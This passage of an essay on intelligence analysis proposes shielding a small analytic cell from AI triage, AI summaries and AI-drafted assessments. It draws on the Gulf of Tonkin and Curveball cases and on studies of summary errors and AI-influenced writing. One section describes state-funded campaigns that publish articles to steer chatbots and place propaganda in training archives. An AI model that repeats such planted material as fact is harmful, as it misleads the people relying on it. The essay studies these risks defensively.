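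Triage instructions, like the prompt for a summary, can reflect the main staff's assumptions, and both groups would then receive evidence chosen to fit those assumptions. The cell could write its own description of the evidence that would change its mind and have the service's technicians use it to run a second triage. Both runs might still miss the same material because they use the same model, so the cell would also need a random sample.

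### Six reports out of fifty-nine

Defenders of automated triage can reply that human sorters also leave out what doesn't fit. In experiments that Huotala and colleagues review, early language models screened papers about as well as master's students, even though the better model found only 42% of the relevant papers. A famous case from the NSA's history also supports this reply.

On the night of 4 August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported that North Vietnamese boats were attacking them. President Johnson ordered air strikes, and Congress gave him wide powers to use force in south-east Asia. In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, the NSA historian Robert Hanyok later concluded from the agency's intercepts that there had been no attack. North Vietnam's navy had spent the night salvaging two boats damaged in a real clash on 2 August.

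Hanyok identified 59 intelligence reports from 3 to 6 August that were relevant to the supposed attack. The chronology the NSA issued that October used six of them, all of which could suggest aggressive intent. The other 53 included evidence that the North Vietnamese didn't know where the destroyers were, and instructions to their boats to stay away from the Americans. Hanyok found no conspiracy. In his account, people in the agency wanted to support the Navy's claim and gave officials only the reports that supported it. The team handling the crisis probably had fewer than ten members, some barely out of language school, and they worked shifts of 12 to 16 hours.

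Louis Giles, the NSA's director of policy, accepted in *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005) that no attack took place but denied that the agency had withheld anything. He argued that the chronology was an internal history with few readers, and that the CIA and other agencies had received all the intercept reporting at the time. In a 2006 reply, *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*, Hanyok pointed out that the covering memorandum doesn't call the chronology an internal history. If Giles is right about the distribution, the leaders' staffs could have found the contrary reports. But the Senate committee that investigated in 1968 received the contents of the chronology, so its members judged the incident from about a tenth of the evidence.

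The case shows that replacing the model with people wouldn't guarantee a fair selection, particularly when those people know which answer their superiors expect. It is weaker evidence about whether people overlook important messages because they are unfamiliar, since analysts had read the 53 reports and written them up before somebody left them out.

The Gulf of Tonkin case also shows an advantage of having several human readers. A Marine listening post at Phu Bai in South Vietnam read one intercept as an attack order. According to Hanyok, the Navy's post at San Miguel in the Philippines translated the same intercept as instructions for refuelling two torpedo boats. Anyone who saw both versions had a reason to doubt the attack. If both posts had used the same model, they would probably have produced the same reading.

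Hanyok also drew a conclusion from an absence of intercepts. On 2 August, American operators had intercepted orders and tracking reports as the boats attacked. On 4 August they listened for similar messages but heard none. The invented cell can't reason this way from its sixty transcripts unless it knows that the triage model would have passed such messages, because the model may have filtered them out.

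Hanyok could reconstruct the selection nearly forty years later because most of the omitted reports were still in the archive. Such a reconstruction is impossible if a service deletes low-scoring messages after a few weeks. The service should keep these messages and their scores at least until the crisis is over and somebody has audited them, and longer if it can afford the storage.

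## Using open sources that AI has summarised or written

A service can keep the recording of a call it intercepts and check it again later, but it has no such control over the neighbour's newspapers and websites. A model may have written the cell's press summary from journalists' articles, or it may have written or translated the articles themselves before anyone in intelligence saw them. An input quarantine can remove the first kind of processing, because the service produced the summary and can give the cell the articles instead. It can only reduce the second kind, because no newspaper has to tell a foreign intelligence service how it produces its articles.

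### OSIRIS

The best-documented summarising tool is the CIA's OSIRIS. Bajak (2024), in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies used it. OSIRIS writes annotated summaries using only unclassified material that is public or on sale. It runs on several companies' models, which Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, declined to name. He told Fortune (2024) that OSIRIS was the only large-scale use of a language model the agency had disclosed, and that the agency used other AI tools to process foreign-language media, including video.

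Ewbank stresses that OSIRIS doesn't produce analytic products, but its summaries can still influence an analyst. According to Popular Science's *The CIA is building its version of ChatGPT*, the agency planned to put citations beside the summaries. These let a careful reader open the original, but they can't show what the summary left out.

The CIA doesn't appear to have published an error rate for the tool. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force intelligence unit lists as an open question how to verify that model-written intelligence summaries are objective and traceable to their sources.

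### What a summary loses

In the invented case, a local newspaper reports that a district governor expects reservists from two battalions to be home by the twelfth, "if all goes well". Nine paragraphs down, it mentions that the district hospital has postponed routine operations. The press summary reads, "Reservists will return home by the twelfth."

The summary drops the governor's hedge and extends a remark about two battalions to the whole call-up. It omits the hospital and makes the return home the point of the story. It also leaves out the governor's name, so a politician's prediction reads like a fact. A hurried editor might have approved each of these cuts.

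Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured overgeneralisation in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They looked for summaries that turned a finding about particular patients into a general claim, a past-tense result into a present-tense one, or a description into a recommendation. One abstract reported that a vein procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully" in certain patients. DeepSeek's summary called it a safe and effective treatment option.

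The table shows the share of 100 medical abstracts for which the newer models added a broad claim of this kind when the abstract had none.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

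Three of the four models did worse when told to avoid inaccuracies. For 100 full-length medical articles, the odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in models' summaries as in summaries medical experts had written for other doctors.

The test is strict, since a change of tense alone counts against a summary, even though many such changes would cause a doctor no problems. Tense matters more to the cell, because "the brigade was in barracks" and "the brigade is in barracks" can lead to opposite conclusions. The tested models are also old. Peters and Chin-Yee finished in March 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on the models of late 2026. The models differed so much that a service should test the one it uses.

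A chatbot that searches for its own sources can make further mistakes. In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news in 14 languages for the European Broadcasting Union's (EBU) *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The EBU and BBC report that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem and 31% had a significant sourcing problem, such as attributing to a broadcaster a false claim it never made. Major accuracy errors affected 20%, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*.

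Gemini raised the average, with sourcing problems in 72% of its answers against less than 25% for each of the other assistants. ASIS International notes that the share of answers about BBC news with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37% in this one, so today's assistants may well do better still.

### Articles that a model wrote

If the cell reads the newspapers instead of the summary, some of what it reads will still come from a model. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI-text detector flagged 9.1% of 186,507 articles from the summer of 2025 as partly or wholly AI-written. Some of the researchers work for the detector's maker. But the detector flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when hardly any newspaper writer could have used such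 a model, so false positives probably explain little of the 9.1%.

The share of articles that a model had helped to write was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It was 8% for articles in English and 31% for those in other languages, mostly Spanish, which may reflect local bilingual papers' reliance on automated translation. For coverage of war and conflict, it was about 4%. The neighbour's press could have a much higher or lower rate than American newspapers. Even at 4%, a cell that read 40 articles a day would have about an 80% chance each day of reading at least one that a model had helped to write.

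The cell would seldom be able to identify AI-written articles from their labels. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. They also checked facts in 100 articles that the detector classified as AI-generated and 100 that it classified as human-written. They found invented claims in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second, including made-up quotations, wrong statistics and misdated events. AI may not have caused the whole difference, since small papers with few editors use it most and might make more mistakes anyway.

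### Articles written for models to read

A government can also publish articles mainly so that models will repeat them. The OECD's *Israel Funds AI Chatbot Manipulation Campaign to Influence Gaza War Narratives*, a July 2026 entry in its log of AI incidents, describes a $46.5 million contract between the Israeli government and Clock Tower X. The firm, owned by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, published hundreds of pro-Israel articles across several websites to influence what chatbots say about the war in Gaza. The entry carries a notice that AI generated its summary, and another that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views. An analyst who cited it as the OECD's finding would be relying on a model's account of other people's reporting.

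The reporting came from Drop Site News. Most of the sites had only a few hundred visitors a month, according to the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026), which reproduces the start of the investigation. The firm had promised "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Its work also went beyond chatbots, as the original $6 million contract required at least 80% of the content to suit young people on platforms such as TikTok, according to Responsible Statecraft. In the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*, Parscale defends the work as getting accurate information into AI systems.

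It is unclear how well this works. Democracy Now!'s *Trump's Former Campaign Manager Working to Influence How AI Chatbots Talk* (2026) reports that when Drop Site asked one chatbot about American military cooperation with Israel, the chatbot's top source was one of the campaign's websites. But when reporters for Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) put wording from one of the sites into ChatGPT, the answer cited none of them.

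Tests of a second campaign also disagree. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes the Israeli-funded Hanover Institute, which published more than 100 unsigned articles in its first month, all with questions as headlines. A detector classified three of them as entirely AI-written apart from the bibliographies. CTech, citing a Politico investigation, reports that ChatGPT and Perplexity used the institute's articles as sources. Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* says the advertising agency behind the institute ran such tests. Novara tried similar questions and found no Hanover citations. A chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a few queries can't resolve the disagreement.

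Larger tests with Russian material produced very different results, probably because they asked about different things. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) cites a study of four chatbots in which only 5% of answers to questions about Kremlin-linked narratives repeated disinformation. The British think tank Demos asked five models about 50 claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation that poses as a human rights group. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of the answers endorsed the material or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate, while 52% rejected or debunked false claims in some way. OpenAI objected that Demos had used a model the company has since retired.

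The highest figure comes from the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). On topics chosen for having little or no mainstream coverage, both Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. When a search finds only propaganda, a model has nothing else to summarise. The invented cell faces this risk because foreign reporters seldom visit garrison towns, so the neighbour's government could easily supply most of what the web contains about them.

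State media can have a similar effect without any secret campaign. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) had four models from 2024 answer questions about disputed territories after retrieving state media articles. Articles from one claimant's outlets moved the answers towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and meant for foreigners. When the models drew on every claimant's media, their answers became more consistent across languages but agreed less often with Wikipedia.

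A service can block a model from retrieving a known propaganda site, but that doesn't help if the model learned the material in training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found about 40,000 English-language pages from a pro-Kremlin network in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, up from 37 a year earlier. Presence in the archive doesn't guarantee an effect on the model. An older Llama model could complete a Russian state article about biological laboratories almost word for word, but the researchers couldn't get it to reproduce anything from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages.

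There is stronger evidence that training on state media can change a model's answers. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, further trained an older open model on 6,400 documents from media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Nearly 80% of the time, when they asked it about Chinese politics in Chinese, its answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's. A model trained on the neighbour's state media might therefore lean towards the neighbouring government's account even when it summarises an independent newspaper, though the researchers tested answers to questions rather than summaries.

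### How the message reaches both groups

Suppose the neighbour's government pays for thirty unsigned articles with headlines such as "Is the spring call-up routine?" Hardly anybody reads them, but the model that writes the press summary finds them, and the cell reads that "regional commentators regard the call-up as routine". The main staff's chatbot gives the same answer. Both groups cite the commentators, so the prime minister sees two papers that appear to have outside support but repeat the neighbour's own message.

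Analysts who read the neighbour's newspapers for themselves would probably never come across the thirty articles, because the sites have almost no human readers. This is one of the clearest benefits of keeping AI summaries away from the cell. The protection is incomplete, because a journalist who consults a chatbot can repeat the message in an article otherwise written entirely by a human.

### From the summary back to a witness

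The cell can't check everything it reads. In an invented example, tracing one article takes 40 minutes and the two analysts who know the language can each spare three hours a day, so together they can trace nine articles a day. Analysts should spend their tracing time on the claims that would change the cell's judgement.

The first step is to read the original article, in its original language if possible. This would restore the governor's hedge and the postponed operations, and show that the "regional commentators" are unsigned articles on an obscure website. But if the analysts open only the articles that the summary cites, a model has still selected what they read. They can partly correct this by reading one or two of the neighbour's newspapers in full each day, which leaves the selection to human editors, whatever their slant. Reading the original also doesn't reveal whether a model wrote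 it.

The analysts then trace each important claim to a named witness or a document. Five articles that all say the exercise ends on the twelfth may rest on one statement from the defence ministry, which would count as one source. A name alone is weak evidence because AI-written articles often contain invented quotations, so the analysts should look for signs that the person exists and said the same thing elsewhere. These checks don't show whether the person is lying. A real person's quotation may also be AI-written. Russell and colleagues found one that appeared to be, in an article that a human seemed to have written. The analysts should also read the cited documents, because the Hanover articles cited real sources, and a real source may not support the claim attached to it.

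The cell should prefer direct observation where it can, such as a diplomat's account of what passed on the road or a satellite picture the service ordered itself. A video from social media is weaker because it may be old or AI-generated, and Tan and colleagues found that people often fail to tell AI-generated photographs from real ones. Even a perfect observation may not reveal intent, since tanks on a railway look much the same whether they are going to an exercise or a war.

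For background, the cell can use archives from before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared and AI-written text became common. Local newspapers from that period could show whether hospitals postponed surgery during the neighbour's earlier exercises. If they never did, the detail in the ninth paragraph deserves much more attention.

The analysts need copies that somebody stored at the time, because a page with an old date may have changed since. Russell and colleagues found a reporter who had apparently republished old stories in AI-assisted versions. Old archives also contain propaganda and machine translations, and even an early date doesn't guarantee that a text was written without generative AI. Bajak reports that a contractor was already using it in 2019 to write evidence summaries for American agencies investigating the fentanyl trade, so the service's own files from those years may contain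 more AI-written text than its newspaper clippings. Analysts also can't use an old archive to learn what has changed since 2022, including whether the neighbour's army now prepares for exercises differently.

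## Handling colleagues' assessments drafted with AI

Finished assessments from other offices are probably the most persuasive papers the cell receives. Their authors know the subject, have read much of the same secret reporting and have usually reached a conclusion. AI now helps write some of these assessments, and the cell can't always tell which.

### The CIA's first AI-generated report

Accounts differ on how much people contributed to the report that the CIA's Michael Ellis disclosed in April 2026. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as having no human involvement, and The Decoder, citing Politico, calls it "fully autonomous". The Special Competitive Studies Project, the non-profit that hosted Ellis's speech, calls it "AI-assisted" in its *AI+Intelligence Summit*. A model might have chosen the sources, written the report and sent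 it out, or people might have chosen the material and approved the text that a model wrote. The CIA doesn't appear to have said which of these happened, what the report was about, which model wrote it, who received it or whether it was right.

The planned AI "co-workers" will probably matter more to a human-only channel than this one report. Ellis expects the CIA to build them into all its analytic platforms within a couple of years. Defense One quotes him as saying that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but it will help draft key judgements, the short conclusions at the top of an assessment, and a busy reader may read nothing else. He also said that analysts were already experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite AI output, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*.

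### What a reader takes from a finished assessment

In the invented case, the transport office sends the cell a paper called "When will the neighbour's exercise end?" It compares the hypothesis that the exercise will end on the twelfth, as announced, with the hypothesis that it will overrun by a week. One sentence puts the chance of an attack at 10%, and the paper ends by expressing high confidence. The title already assumes that this is an exercise, so an analyst could dispute every paragraph and still spend the morning arguing about when it will end.

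The 10% can influence the analyst too. People's estimates tend to stay close to the first number they see, which psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment with about 290 people, *Bias by Necessity* (2026) compared showing a number before the background information with showing it afterwards. Estimates were on average 51% of the way from that number to the truth when people saw it first, and 68% when they saw it last. The paper's reported effect size (0.52 standard deviations) doesn't match its averages, which imply nearly 0.8, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

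A ready answer also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. When the model's answer appeared without participants asking for it, the share of "don't know" replies fell from 35% to 1%. Rewarding right answers and fining wrong ones raised that share only to 7%.

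In the experiment that measured confidence, people who could consult the model were right 10% of the time, and their average confidence was 76 out of 100. Those who couldn't were right 28% of the time, and their average confidence was 30. The comparison group had no advice at all, so a colleague's wrong answer might have had much the same effect. Intelligence analysts also know more about armies than these participants knew about film costumes. But "we can't tell yet" may be the most accurate assessment the cell could give of the mobilisation, and that is harder to write after reading a confident paper.

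The confidence wording in a colleague's assessment may come from the AI that helped draft it. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs of political opinion and then edited an AI version until it reflected their view. More than 10,000 other people rated both versions without knowing which was which. The AI version made writers seem 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. The increase was 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs had seemed unsure and 2.6 points for those who had already seemed sure.

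The AI versions therefore made the writers seem more alike, and readers lost some of the evidence about who had doubts. The cell needs to know if the transport office is guessing and the imagery office is nearly certain. Intelligence services that prescribe fixed terms for likelihood and confidence should lose less of this evidence, as long as a person chooses the terms.

### Drafts that persuade their own writers

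A colleague who starts from an AI draft may come to believe it. In an early experiment, described in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues found that co-writing with an opinionated model affected people's views. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, confirmed this in two further experiments with newer models. The 2,582 participants wrote short essays while a model suggested phrases that favoured one side.

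In the first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), people who wrote with AI suggestions ended up with opinions nearly half a point closer to the model's on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided. Even the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggested words shifted. In the second, the researchers had recorded each person's opinion weeks earlier, so they could see individual opinions shift. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced and denied that the assistant had influenced them.

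*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) suggests how this happens. The researchers interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. The model's suggestions appeared before the writers had worked out what they thought, so the writers began to judge and extend its ideas instead of producing their own. A topic was much more likely to appear in the final essay if the model had suggested it, even after the researchers allowed for text that the writer had accepted directly.

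These models were old, and the researchers had instructed them to favour one side. An agency's drafting tool has no such instruction, but it could still favour "exercise" if somebody gives it a press summary headed "Exercise coverage". The experiments also measured opinions soon after the writing, so nobody knows how long the shift lasts.

The five analysts only read the finished assessment, which seems to affect people less than drafting with AI does. In Williams-Ceci's first experiment, a list of the same arguments moved opinions less than the suggestions did. Röttger and colleagues found that a paragraph written with AI moved readers 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than a human one. The gap was 2.9 points for the paragraphs in which AI had most changed how the writer came across, with no clear difference for the rest. These effects are small for one paragraph. The larger danger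 for the cell is probably that a colleague has sincerely adopted a view suggested by the model and will defend it if an analyst calls to ask.

Warnings about AI's influence on writing have mostly failed. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards, and neither warning reduced the shift. Röttger and colleagues made another 669 writers acknowledge a notice about how AI might distort their text, but the writers still edited the draft only about a quarter of the time and mostly preferred it to their own. In *Human or machine?*, 93% of 60 people who correct translations said they check a text more carefully if they believe AI produced it. They were describing their own habits, however, and the people who ignored Röttger's notice might well have said the same.

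*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports the one contrary result, from an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. People were harder to persuade when they were told that its training data favoured the opposing party. That warning identified a specific bias towards a political opponent, whereas "AI helped to draft this paper" gives an analyst no particular bias to resist. A note that the tool had been given only the neighbour's official statements might work better, though nobody appears to have tested such a note on analysts.

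### One summary, two offices

Circular reporting occurs when a claim returns to its source, or to someone relying on the same source, and looks like independent confirmation. In the invented case, this takes four days. AI drafting makes this old problem easier to miss because a model can reword the claim each time.

1. On Monday the press summary turns the district governor's hedged remark into "Reservists will return home by the twelfth."
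2. On Tuesday the transport office's drafting tool turns the line into "rail demand will fall after the twelfth, when the call-up ends". The supply office, using the same summary, writes that "the army plans to stop issuing field rations on the twelfth".
3. On Wednesday both offices update their papers. The transport office cites the supply office's paper as support for its date, and the supply office cites the transport office's. Both raise their confidence from moderate to high.
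4. On Thursday the cell receives the two papers. One is about trains and the other about food, so an analyst counts two sources that agree on the twelfth.

In the earlier worked example, one paper justified an 81% belief in "exercise", and a second, independent one would raise that to 95%. If the second paper adds nothing, the reader should stay at 81%. A reader who moves to 95% anyway is overconfident by 14 percentage points because they have counted one governor twice.

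To find the loop, the analyst follows the notes under each claim until they reach an original source or return to a paper already on the list, then counts only the original sources. A rise in confidence between two editions is a warning sign when the only new source is another office's paper. The analyst may still have to telephone both offices, because a drafting tool may have used the summary without anyone citing it.

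The best-known precedent, which didn't involve AI, is the case of an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. He sought asylum in Germany and told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants. The US Defense Intelligence Agency sent out almost 100 reports of what he said between January 2000 and September 2001. In March 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported that he had invented his story, and that the American estimate of October 2002 had relied almost entirely on him for its judgement about the mobile plants. The CIA didn't question him in person until March 2004, a year after the invasion of Iraq.

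The commission also described a labelling failure. In May 2002, the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that another defector who had described mobile plants was a fabricator, but it didn't recall his reports. His claims went into the October estimate and Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003.

Curveball was a single source behind many documents, which isn't quite the same as two offices citing each other, but the damage was similar because the number of documents made the evidence look stronger than it was. Tracing all the reports to him would not have been enough, because an analyst would still have had to find out whether he was lying.

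### When the model sets the question

Tracing claims does not address the transport paper's title. Debora Pfaff, a researcher at the National Intelligence University in the United States, argued in June 2026 that generative AI now influences work before the analysis begins, by affecting how analysts frame a problem and which options they construct. Human colleagues also influence each other this way, but a model can re-enter the reasoning repeatedly and at a much larger scale, so it shapes how an analyst's thinking develops as well as single judgements. The analyst's role then shifts from interpreting the evidence to judging the model's interpretation of it.

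Pfaff offers an argument and no measurements, but it fits what Bhat and colleagues saw in their writers. She makes five recommendations:

- Reports should separate what AI contributed from what people did, and describe the prompts.
- Agencies should strengthen or enforce requirements for dissent, devil's advocacy, alternative analysis and structured techniques.
- Analysts should use several AI models together with human judgement, so that the tools don't all push towards one answer.
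- Agencies should train analysts in AI's limits, including its overconfidence.
- Audit logs, validation steps and reviews should establish when AI-derived judgements led to mistakes.

Disclosure, the first of these, is worth having. As with the press summary, the prompt might show that a person had assumed an exercise from the start, but it doesn't list the hypotheses that the model left out. The analyst also receives the disclosure along with the frame, and the experiments with warnings suggest that knowing about an influence often doesn't remove it. The cell can use a label saying that AI drafted the paper to decide where to look, but the question in the title will still have influenced the analyst.

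The other four recommendations go further, but each has a weakness when the aim is an independent second opinion. A devil's advocate who starts from the transport paper will argue that the exercise could end late. Several models may produce the same frame, since they tend to make the same errors. Training is like a long warning and might work better than a short one, but this needs testing. Audits find the problem after the crisis. None of the five recommendations includes having analysts write down their judgment before they see the model's output, which is the most direct way to find out whether the output changed their judgment.

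### Habits that analysts bring with them

A sceptic could say that these precautions come too late. The five analysts may use a chatbot at home to plan holidays and write letters, and some of them worked with AI on the main staff until last year. If using AI has already changed how they think, it still influences the cell's work, even when nothing they read there was processed by AI.

There is some evidence that language models affect how people speak. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues, in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, analysed more than a million recordings of academic talks and podcast episodes. Words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts written with a model's help, and others may have picked up the words from colleagues. In either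 case, an analyst who adopts a model's vocabulary can still judge correctly whether an army is about to attack.

There is much less evidence about judgement. The co-writing experiments show that people's opinions can change during a single session, but they didn't test whether a habit of accepting suggestions affects work done without them. Of the studies described earlier, Spiro's found no clear sign that models' biases had spread to human forecasters, but it was too small to rule this out. In Tan and colleagues' test, everyday exposure to AI evidently hadn't made people's mistakes about photographs resemble models' mistakes.

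The objection is therefore plausible, and it counts against any claim that AI has not influenced the cell's thinking. It is a weaker reason to give up on the cell, because habits picked up from different tools on different subjects should produce more varied errors than one faulty paper that all five analysts read on the same morning. A service could reduce the risk by recruiting some people who seldom use AI, and by having those from the main staff work without AI for a few months before their judgements count, though the length of that period would be a guess.

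### Judging first and logging every change

The cell can limit the influence of other offices' assessments by recording its own judgement before opening them. Forensic laboratories similarly release information to examiners in stages. No intelligence service appears to have published a trial of this approach for AI-drafted papers, so the details below are a proposal.

Each of the five writes a record alone, before any discussion. The record begins with the question in the analyst's own words, which may be "What is the neighbour preparing for?" rather than "When will the exercise end?" It then lists the explanations the analyst considers possible, a probability for each, the reasons and the items they rest on, and the evidence that would change the analyst's mind. "I can't tell" is an acceptable entry. Somebody outside the cell holds the assessments until all five records are in, because even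 a subject line can reveal a conclusion.

The analysts then open the papers one at a time, and log any change with its reason. For a number, they can also calculate the weight of advice, a measure that Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, set out:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A weight of 0 means the analyst ignored the paper, and a weight of 1 means the analyst adopted its number. One analyst's log might look like this (figures invented).

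| What the analyst opened | Its chance of attack | Analyst's estimate before and after | Weight | Reason logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport office's paper | 10% | 40%, then 25% | 0.5 | Gives a date for the end of the call-up |
| Supply office's paper | 10% | 25%, then 19% | 0.4 | A second office agrees on the date |
| Trace of both papers | – | 19%, then 38% | – | Both rest on one governor's hedged remark |

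The first two changes lowered the analyst's estimate from 40% to 19%, a combined weight of 0.7 for what turned out to be a single remark. A colleague should challenge the entry "A second office agrees" because it contains no new fact about the neighbour's army. Without the log, the analyst might have remembered always thinking an attack was unlikely, and nobody would have known what to undo.

Writing a judgement down doesn't make people stick to it. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images and then, at least two weeks later, repeat the task with an AI's estimates. The AI's estimates affected their final answers almost as much as their own first estimates did, and the AI's influence was stronger under time pressure. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast and then saw two AI recommendations. Their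 first forecasts had a weight of only 0.35 in their final ones.

These results count against the fear that writing down a first judgement will make the analysts stubborn. They also show that the final judgement can't count as independent, even if the analysts recorded one earlier. The cell should keep the first judgement unaltered and send it to the prime minister with the revised one and the reasons for the difference.

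The revised judgement may well be better than the original. The AI improved the pathologists' accuracy overall, although in about 7% of cases its advice led them to abandon a correct answer. Rosbach and colleagues explain that it is generally rational to give good advice about half the weight if it is independent of one's own estimate. An assessment by a colleague who has followed the neighbour's railways for twenty years deserves at least that weight, provided it contains the colleague's own view and doesn't rest on material the cell has already used.

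The procedure works best on a new question. By the third week of a crisis, the analysts have read dozens of assessments, and their own judgement on whether an attack is coming will reflect what they read. The cell can still record its judgement before reading colleagues' assessments when a narrower question comes up, such as why the neighbour has just closed a railway line. For the main question, it would need an analyst who has been kept away from those assessments since the crisis began.

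## Setting up an input quarantine

Keeping analysts away from other offices' assessments is one kind of input quarantine. An organisation can also exclude machine translations, have people choose the messages, or even decide without a model which phones to record. Each addition removes another way for AI to influence the cell but requires more staff. No intelligence service appears to have published a design for such a quarantine, so the one proposed here borrows from computer security, forensic science and criminal law.

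### Five grades

The grades are cumulative, so a cell at grade 3 also follows the rules of grades 1 and 2.

| Grade | Added rule | What the organisation must build | Who staffs it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysts use no AI | Computers without AI features | A systems administrator | Everything the analysts read |
| 2 | They read no AI-drafted assessments or summaries | One delivery point for all papers | A gatekeeper outside the cell | Translation, triage and collection |
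| 3 | People who know the language work from originals | Access to recordings, images and full articles | Linguists and an imagery analyst | Triage and collection |
| 4 | People choose which items to read | Access to the unsorted store, searchable by line, sender, place and time | Linguists who know the neighbour's army | Collection |
| 5 | Models do not steer collection for the cell | A reserved share of receivers and satellite time | A collection manager who doesn't see models' suggestions | Leaks, analysts' habits and AI used outside the service |

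Grade 1 takes more work than it seems to, because word processors, email programs and search tools now come with AI features that an update can switch back on. After every update, the administrator has to check that these features are still off.

At grade 2, the transport office's paper and the press summary no longer reach the five analysts, so they receive no ready-made interpretation. The gatekeeper uses the lineage records to decide what to let in, but still has to read a lot of excluded material, and therefore shouldn't brief the analysts or discuss the crisis with them. The cell also loses the transport office's knowledge of railways. The gatekeeper can recover some of it by asking that office for the sources behind its paper and passing on those that qualify.

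Grade 3 would restore the quartermaster's missing "not", because a linguist would hear it on the recording, or at least hear that the line was too bad to be sure. Only two of the five analysts know the language, so the other three would depend on the linguists' translations, which the service should check by blind retranslation. No grade keeps out text that was AI-written before the service collected it, such as a newspaper article drafted by a model, because the collected text counts as an original.

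Grade 4 gives the cell a chance of finding the hospital calls. But nobody can search recordings for a word unless a speech-recognition model has transcribed them, so people have to choose calls by who rang whom, when and from where. The service also has to keep the messages that its triage model rejects, or people will be able to choose only from those the model accepted.

At grade 5, a person could add the railway dispatcher's phone, which the model-ranked list left out. The drawback is that receivers serving the cell can't serve anyone else. The person choosing the phones will also have learned about the neighbour's army partly from years of reports that models selected, so some model influence remains even at this grade.

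### 240 messages out of 100,000

Grade 4 has a severe capacity problem. In the earlier triage example, a service collects 100,000 messages a day, of which 500 (0.5%) are relevant. Six linguists who each read 40 messages a day can read 240 in total. If they choose at random, they will find about one relevant message a day, and none on roughly three days in ten. Reading everything would take 2,500 linguists.

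In that example, a model passed 5,000 messages, 8% of which were relevant. A grade 3 cell could take its 240 messages from those messages, but a grade 4 cell can't, so it needs a watch list drawn up by people who already know which lines and senders matter. The table compares the results (all figures are invented).

| Where the 240 messages come from | Share that is relevant | Relevant messages a day |
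|---|---|---|
| Random sample of everything | 0.5% | 1.2 |
| Weak watch list | 2% | 5 |
| Random sample of what the model passed | 8% | 19 |
| Strong watch list | 20% | 48 |

A cell that moves from grade 3 to grade 4 with a weak watch list will therefore find fewer relevant messages. It may gain some that the model had rejected, but it would lose a lot of other evidence.

A strong list comes from linguists who have followed the neighbour's army for years and know which depot clerk gossips and which exchange the railway uses. A service can't hire such people in the first week of a crisis, and their knowledge can go out of date overnight if the army's officers change phones before an attack.

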